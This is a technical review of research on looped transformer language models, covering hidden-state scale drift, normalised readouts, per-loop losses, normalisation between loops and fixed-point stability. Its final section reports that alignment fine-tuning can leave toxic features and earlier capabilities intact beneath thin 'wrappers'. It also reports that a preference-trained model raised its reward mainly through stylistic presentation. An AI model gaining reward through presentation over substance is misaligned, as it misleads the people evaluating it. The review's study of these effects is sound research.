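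A small looped model published on Hugging Face, *tlab-looped-transformer*, shows similar growth. It has 9 million parameters, a normalised readout, no normalisation between loops and a loss on intermediate loops. Its states have a length of 467 after one loop, 2,334 after eight, 3,977 after 16 and 12,424 after 64. The length increases by about 270 per loop at first and about 180 later, which is much closer to the linear growth that the lemma predicts than to exponential growth. This is a single unreviewed run, so it is only a rough confirmation.

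Sharma and Vu also tried two remedies that leave the hidden state's scale invisible to the loss. One weights the per-loop losses by learned exit probabilities, as Ouro does. Final hidden-state lengths were still 6,470 ± 2,233 at 44M and 4,710 ± 725 at 129M, and they conclude that reweighting a loss does not change which variables it depends on. That is true, but these lengths are about a sixth and a twelfth of those under ordinary per-loop loss, so reweighting evidently influenced the scale a great deal even though it did not control it.

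The other remedy, spectral damping, multiplies the hidden state by a learned factor below 1 between loops. With a factor of 0.9 and a steady radial update, the hidden state's length would level off at nine times the size of the update. But the loss doesn't directly penalize large radial updates, so the hidden state can still become very long. Lengths settled at about 2,400 at 44M and 3,000 at 129M, and one of the three 129M seeds became unstable, with lengths above 100,000. In separate experiments with looped models trained by denoising, a loss applied directly to the hidden states could prevent the drift.

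Scale therefore stayed small in every condition where a loss depended on it and became large in every condition where none did. This is good evidence for the claim about control in this training set-up, because Sharma and Vu varied whether a loss depended on scale, rather than only observing that a hidden variable moved. The penalty strengthens the evidence because it makes a loss depend on scale by a different route.

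Growth is not always this extreme with a normalised readout. In *Loop-Count Schedules in Looped Transformers*, Kolokolov (2026) trained pre-norm models of 46 to 110 million parameters on 2 billion tokens, also with a normalised readout and no normalisation between passes. When he ran a model for up to six passes after training it with two, its hidden states lengthened by only about 9% per pass.

Several differences could account for this. Kolokolov loops each block separately and multiplies each repeated update by a learned gate between 0 and 1. His models reuse the input embeddings as the output matrix, which breaks the rescaling symmetry. His weight decay was also much stronger. Over the whole run, it alone would shrink a weight by about 87%, compared with about 14% for Sharma and Vu's smaller model. Neither study varied these factors one at a time, so we don't know which matters. But the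 comparison suggests that invisibility only permits drift, and that other parts of the training recipe determine how far it goes.

### What the extra loops were worth

Sharma and Vu's practical concern is adaptive depth, in which a looped model could stop early on easy text and run more loops on hard text. This requires usable predictions after early loops and better ones after later loops. The terminal-only models fail the first requirement badly, as their one-loop perplexities show. At 129M with normalised readouts, the loss is 5.52 after one loop, then 4.80, 3.18 and finally 1.54, because training applied no loss to the earlier readouts.

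Per-loop loss fixes the early predictions with both normalised and raw readouts. With normalised readouts, the later loops barely change perplexity, which goes from 5.58 to 5.59 at 44M and from 4.98 to 4.97 at 129M. With raw readouts, it falls from 5.14 to 4.94 at 44M and from 4.68 to 4.55 at 129M. The controls behave much like the raw models. Perplexity falls from 5.20 to 5.00 at 44M and from 4.70 to 4.55 at 129M with final-only normalisation, and from 5.22 to 5.00 and from 4.67 to 4.53 with the norm penalty.

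This makes some measures of efficiency misleading. Sharma and Vu tested a rule that stops looping once the gap between the two highest scores, averaged over the sequence, is large enough. They set the threshold to keep perplexity within 1% of the four-loop value. The normalised models stopped after the first loop on every sequence, which made them 3.4 to 3.8 times faster than running all four loops. The raw models used about two loops on average and were 1.6 to 2.1 times faster. The normalised models had the larger speedup only because they gain nothing from further loops. A raw 129M model limited to one loop runs at the same speed as its normalised counterpart and has a perplexity 0.30 lower. Sharma and Vu took these measurements by scoring existing text, and they caution that speeds may differ when a model generates text.

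The gains from extra loops are real but small. The drop in perplexity from 5.14 to 4.94 lowers the loss by 0.04 nats, and the raw 129M model's loss fell by 0.03 nats.

About 70% of the raw models' advantage after four loops is also present after one, before growth from loop to loop can have slowed anything down. At 44M, the raw model leads the normalised one by 0.44 after one loop and 0.65 after four. At 129M, the leads are 0.30 and 0.42. Drift during training could still have harmed the shared weights.

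### Whether drift explains the lost depth

Sharma and Vu attribute the useless loops to the activity lemma's effect, in which very long states hardly change direction and so later loops hardly change the prediction. They tested the role of scale growth by clamping the scale in a trained model. The first loop runs normally, and after each later loop the clamp resets every token's scale to its value after loop 1, before the readout and the next loop. This removed the growth and barely increased the loss. The trained model evidently does not rely on its growing scale, and the growth seems to do it little harm. If growth after loop 1 had been all that stopped later loops from improving the prediction, removing it should have made some difference.

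The clamp experiment has two limits. The clamp holds the scale at its loop-1 value, which may already be large enough to keep the direction nearly fixed. It also acts only after training. A model trained throughout with long states may never have learned to do anything useful in later loops, and shortening the states afterwards wouldn't change that.

The terminal-only models are harder to reconcile with the explanation. With normalised readouts, their typical states are at least about twice as long as those of the per-loop models, yet they use their loops heavily. At 129M, the fourth loop alone cuts the loss from 3.18 to 1.54. They also reach a lower perplexity after four loops than the per-loop models with normalised readouts, 5.04 against 5.59 at 44M and 4.66 against 4.97 at 129M. Under terminal-only loss, a raw readout does slightly better than a normalised one at 44M and slightly worse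 at 129M. A loop can still change the prediction when the state is long if its update is large enough.

We can use the published update sizes to estimate how far the states turn. If the scale grows by the same radial amount $a$ in every loop, it is about $ka$ after $k$ loops. An update with a perpendicular part $b_\perp$ then turns the state by about $b_\perp/(ka)$ radians. At loop 10, this gives the following angles for the models trained with per-loop loss.

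| Model | Readout | Radial part | Perpendicular part | Estimated turn at loop 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 44M | Normalised | 257.81 | 15.45 | 0.34° |
| 44M | Raw | 0.27 | 0.05 | 1.1° |
| 129M | Normalised | 13.99 | 14.86 | 6.1° |
| 129M | Raw | 0.51 | 0.08 | 0.9° |

At 44M the estimate agrees with Sharma and Vu's explanation, since the normalised model turns about a third as far as the raw one. At 129M the estimate goes against it, since the normalised model turns nearly seven times as far as the raw one. But the extra loops didn't improve the normalised models at either size.

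The weak point of this estimate is that it assumes steady growth. In the 129M normalised model, a radial part of 14 would add about 450 per loop to the length of a state with 1,024 entries, or 1,800 over four loops. That is close to the median length of 2,132 but far below the mean of 26,426. The states of some tokens must therefore have grown much faster in the early loops than the late average implies, and those states would turn less than the table shows.

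Dividing the perpendicular updates by the lengths measured after loop 4 avoids this assumption. The number of entries cancels when we compare two models of the same size. With median lengths, the normalised model turns about 17% less than the raw one at 44M and 13% less at 129M, but rounding in the published figures could explain these differences. With mean lengths, it turns 80% less at 44M and 50% less at 129M. So the typical token's state turns about as far in both models, because the normalised model's larger updates offset its longer state. Only the tokens in the long tail look frozen, and the calculation may understate how far they turn, because it uses the average update and theirs are probably larger.

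All these estimates use updates averaged from loop 10 onwards, but the models were trained and tested with four loops, and updates in those loops could be quite different. In the available figures, one method supports the explanation at one size and another supports it for the tail, but the support is not consistent. Measuring how much each token's state turns in loops 2, 3 and 4 would test the explanation much better than these estimates do.

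Another possible cause is that training requires a usable answer after the first pass. Kolokolov varied this requirement by changing the number of passes during training. When the number ranged from one to six, some training steps scored the output of a single pass. The learned gates on later passes then fell mostly to between 0.1 and 0.5, and extra passes improved the loss by less than 0.09 nats. When the number ranged from two to four, most gates stayed much higher and the best model did slightly better. Kolokolov concludes that a model that must answer after one pass does most of its computation in that pass, leaving only small corrections for later ones.

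At every training step, per-loop loss requires the model to answer after one loop, which may be why even Sharma and Vu's scale-controlled models gained so little from extra loops. It can't explain the difference between normalised and raw readouts, because models with either readout had to meet this requirement. That difference must come from something connected with the readout, whether the freezing of the direction or an effect on training.

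Kolokolov also measured direction separately from scale. In his model trained with exactly two passes, the hidden state's direction changed less with each additional pass, but the average loss rose from 2.92 at two passes to 3.75 at six. The direction was settling towards a state that the output matrix had never been trained to decode. He took medians over tokens because a few tokens moved far more than the rest, much as a few tokens dominate Sharma and Vu's average lengths.

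The small Hugging Face model also gives reason to doubt Sharma and Vu's explanation. Its hidden states lengthen throughout and its readout is unaffected by their scale, but its loss still falls from 3.96 after one loop to 3.66 after ten. This improvement of 0.30 nats is several times what any of Sharma and Vu's per-loop models achieved. The models differ in too many ways for this to refute the explanation, but it does show that loops can be useful even when states drift under a normalised readout and intermediate loops have their own losses.

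### Raw readouts and the norm penalty

The comparison between raw and normalised readouts is confounded because, with a raw readout, a longer state makes the model's predictions more confident. Suppose the output scores for three tokens are $(2, 1, 0)$, which gives the first token a probability of 0.665. Doubling the state doubles the scores to $(4, 2, 0)$ and raises that probability to 0.867. If the first token occurs, the loss falls from 0.41 to 0.14, but if the second occurs, it rises from 1.41 to 2.14. The loss therefore discourages states so long that the model's confidence exceeds its accuracy. This plausibly explains why raw readouts keep the length in the tens.

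It also means that raw models express certainty about each token differently. In *Gated Normalization Removal and Scale Anchoring in Pre-Norm Transformers*, Kanavalau, Amo Alonso and Lall (2026) found that in transformers without loops, the final normalisation anchors the scale of the last hidden state, and a model without it can reduce its loss by enlarging its scores. A raw model's lower perplexity could therefore come partly from better-calibrated confidence and have little to do with the loop.

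The results with the norm penalty address this part of the objection. Models with the penalty read their states through RMSNorm, so the length of a state can't affect how confident the predictions are, but their four-loop perplexities of 5.00 and 4.53 are close to the raw models' 4.94 and 4.55. The successful models appear to have short states in common.

But shortening the states has another effect, which the penalty doesn't remove. Through a normalised readout, the gradient along the visible directions is inversely proportional to the state's length. Adam can compensate if all the gradients are small, because it rescales them, but it can't compensate for differences between tokens in the same batch. In the 44M per-loop model, a token at the 99th percentile has a state about 115 times as long as the median, so an equal change in its state affects the loss far less. The model might learn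 less from such tokens. If so, the penalty would improve perplexity by making training more even across tokens, without needing to free any later loop to turn the state. This would fit with most of the improvement already being present after one loop, but Sharma and Vu's conditions don't isolate this effect.

The norm penalty is a remedy that takes one line of code and uses hidden states the model has already computed. Sharma and Vu recommend it as a baseline for anyone who wants to keep normalised readouts, but do not claim it is optimal. The penalty pulls every state towards zero length, while Kanavalau and colleagues use a loss that pulls the scale towards a fixed target. The difference may matter because next-token loss through normalised readouts does little to stop all the states from shrinking together. The penalty's strength $\lambda$ and the length of training could then determine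 the final scale.

The one outside trial of the penalty gave mixed results. A version of *tlab-looped-transformer* with a norm penalty had a perplexity of 37.52, against 38.86 without it. However, 88% of its apparently larger gain from looping came from a worse first loop, whose loss rose by 0.23 nats. The range of loop counts that gave good results also narrowed, from 6–17 to 6–14. The model's documentation lists gradient clipping as a confound. In Sharma and Vu's models the penalty improved the first loop, so its side effects may depend on its strength and on the rest of the training recipe.

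### Tests at 1.4 billion parameters

Sharma and Vu ran a simpler check on the published 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro model, multiplying its final hidden state by factors from 0.1 to 10 just before the readout. The loss hardly changed, but when they skipped the final RMSNorm, the same rescaling changed it sharply. This confirms that the readout of a large, fully trained model is insensitive to the hidden state's scale. It is not evidence that the scale drifts, because Ouro resets it between loops. On WikiText-103, Ouro's perplexity stopped improving by the third loop and stayed almost flat from the fourth to the eighth.

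Another experiment used two models with Ouro's architecture, trained from scratch on about 1.3 billion tokens of web text, one with the normalised readout and one without. Both kept the normalisation between loops. The radial share of the gradient was about 0.004% with the normalised readout and 6.8% without it. The losses on Ouro's training objective were almost equal, at 4.99 and 5.00.

When the last loop's readout was used alone, its loss was 8.50 in the normalised model and 98.36 in the raw one. Dividing the raw model's final state by ten reduced its loss to 11.02. Sharma and Vu treat these figures as diagnostics that need not match the training objective, which mixes the scores from all the loops according to their exit probabilities. Even so, a loss of 98 means extreme confidence in wrong answers. The raw model's loss on the mixture depended on scale, but that was not enough to give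 the last loop a sensible scale of its own.

Looping barely helped either of these models. On held-out web text, the normalised model's loss fell from 6.789 after one loop to 6.784 after four, and the raw model's fell from 6.772 to 6.768. The scale of their hidden states was bounded, so drift can't explain why the extra loops helped so little. Something other than drift can therefore produce the symptom that Sharma and Vu attribute to drift in their smaller models.

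It is unclear how much weight this deserves, because both models had barely begun to learn. Their losses were near 6.8, which corresponds to perplexities of about 870 to 880. Their average accuracy on nine multiple-choice tests was 32.6% and 32.4%, while random guessing would score about 32.8%, given the number of options in each test. The raw model gave somewhat higher probability to correct answers, but a model at this stage may have nothing worth refining in a second loop. Sharma and Vu present the experiment as a check on scale, not a controlled comparison, because it has one run per condition and omits terminal-only loss.

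They also acknowledge that their controlled evidence comes from two small model sizes and one corpus. They expect that normalising between loops may avoid the failure by construction. *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models* disputes this, based on experiments that change the loop but not the readout.

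## Experiments that change the loop instead of the readout

In October 2026, Viakhirev, Borodin and colleagues tested Sharma and Vu's expectation that normalising between loops might prevent the failure. In *Agreement rather than normalisation keeps depth reusable in looped language models*, they kept the readout fixed and varied only whether the model rescales its hidden state between loops. Removing the rescaling from trained models destroyed their performance, but small models trained without it from the start did better than those trained with it.

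### Removing the normalisation from Ouro

Ouro applies one RMSNorm module to the state at the end of every loop, and the result goes both to the readout and back into the block. Viakhirev and colleagues kept the module at the last loop and skipped it at every earlier one. This changes only the state that re-enters the block and adds no weights. With a single loop there is nothing to skip, and the modified models matched the originals exactly.

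The main task was to evaluate a Boolean circuit, with four worked examples in the prompt. Half the answers were true and half false, so guessing scores 0.5. The table gives accuracy by number of loops. Both models were trained with four loops.

| Model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro-2.6B, as released | 0.530 | 0.584 | 0.627 | 0.642 | 0.598 | 0.583 |
| Ouro-2.6B, normalisation removed | 0.530 | 0.500 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
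| Ouro-1.4B, as released | 0.471 | 0.591 | 0.600 | 0.619 | 0.550 | 0.524 |
| Ouro-1.4B, normalisation removed | 0.471 | 0.090 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

A model that always gave the same one of the two answers would score 0.5, so a score of zero means the most probable token was no longer either of them.

The entropy of the predictions, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability, shows how this happened. An even split between two tokens has an entropy of 1 bit, and an even spread over Ouro's whole vocabulary has roughly 15. Without the normalisation, entropy rose from 0.79 bits after one loop to 12.5 after two, and stayed near 12 up to 16 loops. An entropy of 12 bits is equivalent to choosing at random among about 4,000 tokens. By 32 loops entropy had fallen to 5.7 bits, but only because the model now gave the same wrong token for most questions.

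During this collapse, the length of the hidden state stayed below 2.021 times its length after one loop at every loop count tested, so runaway growth can't explain the failure.

Viakhirev and colleagues also tested whether the hidden state still held the answer in a form that Ouro's readout could no longer use. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the correct answer from the hidden state after four loops. On the released Ouro-2.6B, the probe scored 0.674, slightly above the model's own 0.642. On the modified version, it scored 0.556, against 0.519 for a probe trained on shuffled answers. The modified model's hidden state no longer held the answer in a form that a linear probe could find, so the change had damaged the loop's computation as well as the match between state and readout.

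These measurements rule out runaway growth, but scale could still have had a smaller effect. A state that skips the normalisation may re-enter the block at a length the block wasn't trained on, which changes how much each update changes the state's direction. An RMSNorm module like Ouro's also multiplies each entry by a learned weight, so removing the module can itself change the state's direction. Removing only the rescaling and keeping the weights would separate the two effects.

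In a further test, Ouro-2.6B normalised its state only at every second, fourth or eighth loop, and always at the last. With four loops, accuracy fell from 0.642 to 0.496, no better than guessing, when the model normalised at every second loop, and to zero when it normalised only at the last. Ouro therefore depends strongly on the normalisation, but the test doesn't show why. Accuracy would fall in the same order if every looped model needed normalisation, or if a trained model merely needed the loop it was trained with.

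The reverse experiment, adding a normalisation to Huginn, did not help to decide between these explanations because Huginn did too poorly on the tasks for the comparison to mean anything. Its accuracy on circuits after 32 loops was 0.448 before the change and 0.446 after it. The addition may also have been nearly redundant, since Huginn already normalises its state after each attention and feed-forward step.

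### Training without the normalisation

To separate the two explanations, Viakhirev and colleagues trained models of 19 million parameters from scratch, with six layers and four loops. Half the models normalised the state between loops, and all had a normalised readout. They used 16 random seeds for each version of each task.

One task was again to evaluate circuits. In the other, the model looked up one of eight entries in a map, so guessing scores 0.125.

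| Task | Normalised between loops | 1 loop | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits | No | 0.790 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.981 | 0.932 |
| Circuits | Yes | 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.963 | 0.772 | 0.618 | 0.584 |
| Lookup | No | 0.979 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.952 | 0.817 |
| Lookup | Yes | 0.556 | 0.910 | 0.988 | 0.946 | 0.781 | 0.713 |

The two versions are closest at the trained loop count, and the normalised one gets worse with either fewer or more loops. On circuits at 16 loops, a randomly chosen model without normalisation beats a randomly chosen model with it about 93% of the time. The gap is smaller on the lookup task, and at 32 loops it is no longer statistically significant.

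Without normalisation, the state's length grew from 366 to 1,772, a factor of 4.84, and accuracy held up, whereas accuracy fell with normalisation even though the length changed by a factor of only 1.45. This is the opposite of what one would expect if growth caused the failure.

Viakhirev and colleagues suggest that the growth in the state's length may have helped. As the state lengthens, each update changes its direction less. Sharma and Vu blame this slowing for making later loops useless, but here it would let the direction settle, so the readout would keep receiving states like those it was trained on. Normalising between loops prevents the slowing, so after 32 loops the state may have moved well away from where it was after four. Nobody measured how much each update changed the state's direction in these models, so this explanation is a conjecture.

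### What has to agree with what

Viakhirev and colleagues explain both experiments by arguing that the loop and the readout must match. Training fits the readout to the states that one particular loop produces, so changing the loop afterwards breaks the model, even if a model trained with the changed loop from the start would have worked well.

They tested this on six of the small models trained with normalisation. Removing the normalisation lowered median accuracy on circuits after four loops from 0.998 to 0.639. They then froze the loop and retrained only the readout, which raised accuracy to 0.756, recovering about a third of the lost accuracy. Ten times as much retraining added almost nothing. When they also retrained the last layer of the block, accuracy returned to 0.996. On the lookup task, retraining the readout alone again recovered about a third of the lost accuracy, and retraining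 it with the last layer recovered 98% within 30 steps.

They conclude that the damage lies in the last layer together with the readout. The full recovery is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because the last layer runs in every loop and holds 4.2 million of the model's 19 million parameters. Retraining it changes the whole computation, so the model may have learned a new loop instead of repairing the connection between the old loop and its readout. Some of the gain from retraining the readout also came from extra training, since accuracy rose from 0.578 to 0.671 even with one loop, where removing the normalisation has no effect.

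Agreement also can't be the whole explanation, and Viakhirev and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient. Both versions of the small model ran with the loop they were trained with, but only one kept its accuracy at high loop counts. Something about the normalised loop itself must have made the difference.

### What the results contradict

The two studies varied different parts of the model and tested it on different kinds of task.

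| | Sharma and Vu | Viakhirev and colleagues, Ouro | Viakhirev and colleagues, small models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | Normalised or raw | Normalised | Normalised |
| Normalisation between loops | None | Present, or removed after training | Present or absent throughout training |
| Training loss | Last loop or every loop | Every loop, weighted by exit probability | Not stated |
| Test | Predicting Wikipedia text | Circuits and pointer-following | Circuits and lookup |
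| Runs | 3 seeds per condition | Two released models | 16 seeds per condition |

Viakhirev and colleagues do not state whether the loss for the small models applied after every loop, but the models' scores suggest that it applied only after the last. On the lookup task, the normalised models scored 0.556 after one loop, although the other models show that one pass through six layers is enough to score 0.979. A loss after every loop would probably have raised the one-loop score most of the way to 0.979. If so, we can learn little from the small models about per-loop loss, which is the case Sharma and Vu care most about.

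The results contradict the idea that extra loops fail because the state's scale grows. Ouro failed with almost no growth, and the small models kept working while their states grew nearly fivefold. They also show that normalising between loops doesn't guarantee that a model can safely run longer than it was trained to.

These experiments do not contradict the claim that training leaves scale uncontrolled. In the small models without normalisation, the readout removed scale before the loss was computed, and scale grew. No model in the study had a loss that depended on scale, so the study can't show whether such a loss would have stopped the growth.

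The growth was also much milder than in Sharma and Vu's experiments. Their 44M models have hidden states of the same dimension, and with a normalised readout and terminal-only loss those states reached a length of about 5,700 after only four loops. Viakhirev and colleagues trained for roughly 4,600 steps instead of 50,000, which left less time for drift. Their models also reuse the input embeddings as the output matrix, so they lack the exact rescaling symmetry described earlier. Growth that was harmless at 1,772 might not be harmless at 50,000. Viakhirev and colleagues say they have not shown that removing the normalisation is safe at any loop count.

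The two papers also define failure differently. For Sharma and Vu, a model fails when later loops stop improving its predictions, whereas Viakhirev and colleagues look for extra loops that spoil a correct prediction. A model whose state has almost stopped changing direction would fail the first test and pass the second. The small models without normalisation already scored 0.999 after four loops, so the next 28 could improve almost nothing. When Viakhirev and colleagues gave the lookup models chains of two to four lookups, which training had not included, every version scored at most 0.030, and extra loops, though fairly harmless in these models, did not help.

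Within the four trained loops, however, accuracy on circuits in the models without normalisation rose from 0.790 after one loop to 0.999 after four. So moderate growth in scale does not stop a model from using its loops, though this may depend on where the loss applies.

### Normalised loops that hold up

Normalisation doesn't always make extra loops harmful. NVIDIA's Dory1.0-4B, which Fishman, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Dory1.0-4B*, describe, is a looped model with four billion parameters that normalises at both ends of every loop:

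$$u_t = N(s_{t-1} + x), \qquad s_t = N(F(u_t))$$

Here $s_t$ is the state after loop $t$, $F$ is the looped block, $N$ rescales each token's vector to a fixed length, and $x$ is the output of the opening layers. Training used a random number of loops, from one to four, with a next-token loss only after the last. On the maths test MATH-500, the base model scored 60.6% with one loop and 69.4% with either four or eight. On the general-knowledge test MMLU, it scored 68.2% with one loop and 71.2% with either four or eight.

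A fair comparison of such results must account for how far each model runs beyond its training depth. Viakhirev and colleagues showed this with three unnormalised models that each apply 24 layers per token in training, as four loops of six layers, two loops of twelve, or one pass through 24. At eight times their training depth, the models scored 0.907, 0.918 and 0.828 on circuits, with no significant differences across six seeds. Looping appeared much better when each model ran for 32 loops, with scores of 0.907, 0.838 and 0.490, but 32 loops is 8, 16 and 32 times their respective training depths.

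Eight loops is only twice the largest loop count used to train Dory, but at the same multiple the small normalised models had already fallen from 0.963 to 0.772 on circuits. One likely reason for the difference is that Dory's readout was trained on states from several loop counts, whereas the small models' readout was trained for four loops. Dory also adds $x$ at every loop, which the small models are not described as doing. Fishman and colleagues did not train a version without normalisation, so their results show only that normalisation is compatible with extra loops.

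In Dory, gradients flow back through only the final loop, so they never reach the states of earlier loops in the same run. Those states are still usable, presumably because all the loops share their weights and each of the first four is sometimes the final loop.

### Fixed points

In *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers*, Labovich (2026) argues for normalisation on theoretical grounds. He argues that if a looped model is to run indefinitely without spoiling its answer, its state should approach a fixed point, which the loop maps to itself. The fixed point must also be attracting, so small disturbances die away, and it must depend on the input.

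One-number loops show why the last condition is difficult. The rule $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t$ has an attracting fixed point at 0, but every starting value converges to it, so the input is lost. Adding the input $x_0$ at every step gives $x_{t+1} = 0.5\,x_t + x_0$, whose fixed point, $2x_0$, varies smoothly with the input. Labovich calls this repeated use of the input "recall". He proves, under a mild assumption, that for almost all weights a loop without recall has at most countably many fixed points, so the input can only select among points already determined by the weights.

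Recall alone doesn't make the fixed points attracting. In a one-dimensional residual loop $x + h(x)$, each step multiplies a small disturbance by $1 + h'(x)$, so the disturbance dies away only if $h'$ lies between $-2$ and 0. In a large model, a similar condition must hold in every direction. Normalising the result of each loop multiplies this factor by another, which is often small enough to bring the product below 1.

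Labovich tested the theory on one-layer transformers, trained with at most 30 loops and then run for 500 on problems harder than those in training. The best normalised model beat the best unnormalised one by 13 percentage points on sudoku and 4.5 on chess, and both solved a running-parity task. When he recalculated the multiplier on disturbances at the same states without the normalisation's contribution, it rose substantially, which supports his explanation. He treats the conditions as necessary but not sufficient, because some models that met them still did poorly.

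Normalisation has the opposite effect here to the one Viakhirev and colleagues found. Labovich's models had recall, were trained with varying numbers of loops, and were tested on problems where more computation could help. Dory shares the first two features. Normalisation plausibly works well with recall and varied loop counts and badly without them, but no experiment has varied these features one at a time.

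With recall, a hidden state that is much longer than the input added to it also causes a problem, because the input hardly affects the sum. In *How to Loop Your Transformer* (2026), hidden states in models of 100 million parameters were consistently much larger than the token embeddings. The paper normalises the two vectors just before combining them. This removes one harm of a large scale but does not control the scale itself, since the block can still produce a state of any length.

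Attracting fixed points can keep extra loops from making an answer worse, but they don't ensure that those loops improve it. *Learning to Extrapolate in Depth with Looped Transformers* (2026) studies a looped attention block on graph problems harder than those it was trained on. Running the block for more loops than in training can help, but only within a finite range of depths.

### Motion that does not matter

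If the norm of a model's state grows with every loop, the state never reaches a strict fixed point. Its direction may still settle, and a normalised readout depends only on direction. A test that requires the whole state to stop changing would therefore classify a finished computation as unfinished.

Park and Rusch (2026), in *Looped Reasoning Finishes Earlier Than You Think*, build a model around this distinction, using rotation instead of scale. Their Quotient Recurrent Reasoner (QRR) represents each token's state as a list of complex numbers. Rotating all the numbers for one token by the same angle has no effect on the prediction. The block is designed so that a rotated input produces the same output with the same rotation, so the angle never affects anything else in the state. QRR measures convergence by comparing each state with the next after removing the best-fitting rotation:

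$$r(z) = \min_g \frac{\|T(z) - g \cdot z\|}{\|z\|}$$

Here $T$ is one pass of the loop and $g$ ranges over separate rotations for each token. The model stops when $r$ has stayed small for long enough.

On hard sudoku puzzles, QRR stopped after a median of 27 steps, compared with 122 for the Fixed-Point Reasoning Model (FPRM), an earlier looped model that stops only when its whole state has settled. QRR failed to stop on 2% of puzzles, but when it did stop, its answer was wrong 0.1% of the time, compared with 8.9% for FPRM. On mazes with a single solution, QRR took slightly longer than FPRM, 42 steps against 36. The designs also differ in other ways, so the symmetry may not account for all of the improvement. But a version of QRR that allowed only one shared rotation for all tokens still solved 91.3% of the sudoku puzzles and never met its stopping rule, which suggests that the tokens keep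 rotating separately after the answer has settled.

Park and Rusch also found that FPRM's state tends to jump back and forth between two sides of a solution when it gets close. Removing this oscillation once, near the solution, made the state settle sooner and left the answer unchanged. Suppressing it throughout the earlier steps made the model less accurate. So the shape of a movement in the hidden state isn't enough to tell whether removing it would reduce accuracy.

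The rotation in QRR fits Sharma and Vu's definition of a readout blind spot, since the loop carries it forward and changes it but no loss depends on it. It is harmless because it never affects the visible part of the state. Scale in a pre-norm loop does affect the visible part, so it can do harm, but it can also receive an indirect gradient from later losses. Harmful drift is therefore most likely where that gradient is too weak to correct it, or where no loss applies, as in loops beyond the trained count. The small unnormalised models ran for up to 28 such loops with their scale unchecked, and they kept more of their accuracy than the models whose scale stayed nearly constant.

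## What output training does to variables it does not read

The experiments on looped models mostly concern scale, which is one number per token. To test whether a loss on outputs also leaves other internal variables unconstrained, we need experiments that fix or train a network's outputs and then examine its internals. In some of these, networks with the same outputs have very different internals, and in others, training a network on one set of outputs gives it a skill on outputs that the loss never included.

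### One picture, two networks

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares small networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns the pixel's colour. Running it on every pixel produces the picture. Each hidden neuron also has a value at every pixel, so its behaviour over all inputs can be drawn as a picture too.

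The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A user saw 15 images at a time and picked one or more as parents of the next generation. An evolutionary algorithm then varied the weights of the networks behind the chosen images and occasionally added neurons and connections. Nobody set a target, but one line of descent produced a skull. Kumar and colleagues rewrote this network in ordinary layers without changing its computation. They then gave the same architecture new random weights and trained it by stochastic gradient descent (SGD) to reproduce the skull's colour at every pixel, which produced a skull that looks identical to the original.

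The two networks differ in their hidden neurons. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and separate neurons correspond to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the two halves match only at the output, after 12 layers of irregular patches. When Kumar and colleagues varied single weights in the evolved network, one weight opened and closed the mouth and another made the skull wink, while the rest of the image stayed coherent. In the trained network, varying any single weight distorted the picture. The published examples were hand-picked to show both networks at their best, but the full set is public. The contrast also held when they varied the weights along random directions, so it doesn't depend on examining weights or neurons individually.

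Two networks that give the same outputs on their training data usually differ on other inputs. These two give the same output at every pixel, and the pixels are the only inputs, so any loss computed on the outputs is equal for both.

This differs from Sharma and Vu's blind spot because the loss does depend on the skull network's hidden neurons. Changing them would generally spoil the picture and produce a gradient. But once the picture is right, the gradient is zero, and every arrangement that draws it has the same loss. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects this to gauge symmetry, in that the networks are equivalent when only their outputs are observed but respond differently to an intervention on their internals.

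If the loss doesn't determine which arrangement a network ends up with, the network's history must. In the Picbreeder skull's ancestry, symmetry appeared long before anything like a skull, and later images inherited it. SGD instead optimized directly for the target image. Kumar and colleagues do not attribute the disorder to SGD itself, because when Woolley and Stanley had earlier used Picbreeder's own algorithm to reach Picbreeder images as fixed targets, the resulting networks were much larger than the originals, which hints at the same disorder.

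The skull example proves that networks with very different internals can produce the same outputs. It doesn't prove that this is common in large models, because the networks are tiny and each learned one image. For language models, Kumar and colleagues point to an output error. GPT-3 correctly counted 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers as 9 things, but counted 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese as 10 in all three trials. This suggests that GPT-3 used separate procedures for the same sum, but a loss can correct the error because it appears in the output. GPT-4 gets both right, and we can't tell from its answers whether it has one procedure for addition or several that all work. Kumar and colleagues leave open whether more data would merge the procedures.

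### What fine-tuning leaves in place

Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, usually to change its behaviour. A loss on the outputs can reward the new behaviour even if whatever produced the old one remains intact. According to *TuCo* (2025), Jain and colleagues found this in synthetic tasks, where fine-tuning formed "wrappers" around capabilities from the original training. The wrappers were usually in a small part of the network, and further fine-tuning easily removed them.

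*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (2024) applied this kind of analysis to natural language. It studied the use of preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers, to reduce toxic text. Training changed the model's behaviour, but the features behind the toxic text remained.

More recent work suggests that features may not simply persist through fine-tuning. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) used sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The autoencoders were trained before fine-tuning and then frozen, so the same set of features could be compared before and after. The overall geometry of the hidden states hardly changed, but the active features changed substantially, including features for code when the fine-tuning task had no explicit programming.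 Some of this may be measurement error, because an autoencoder fitted to the old model may describe the new one less well. If the effect is real, fine-tuning changed internal variables that its examples did not appear to require changing.

The loss doesn't determine which features a model uses to lower it, either. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) measured which features do this in preference training. In a 9-billion-parameter model, style features had almost six times the effect of features related to alignment. The training rewarded better answers, but the model improved its score mainly through presentation.

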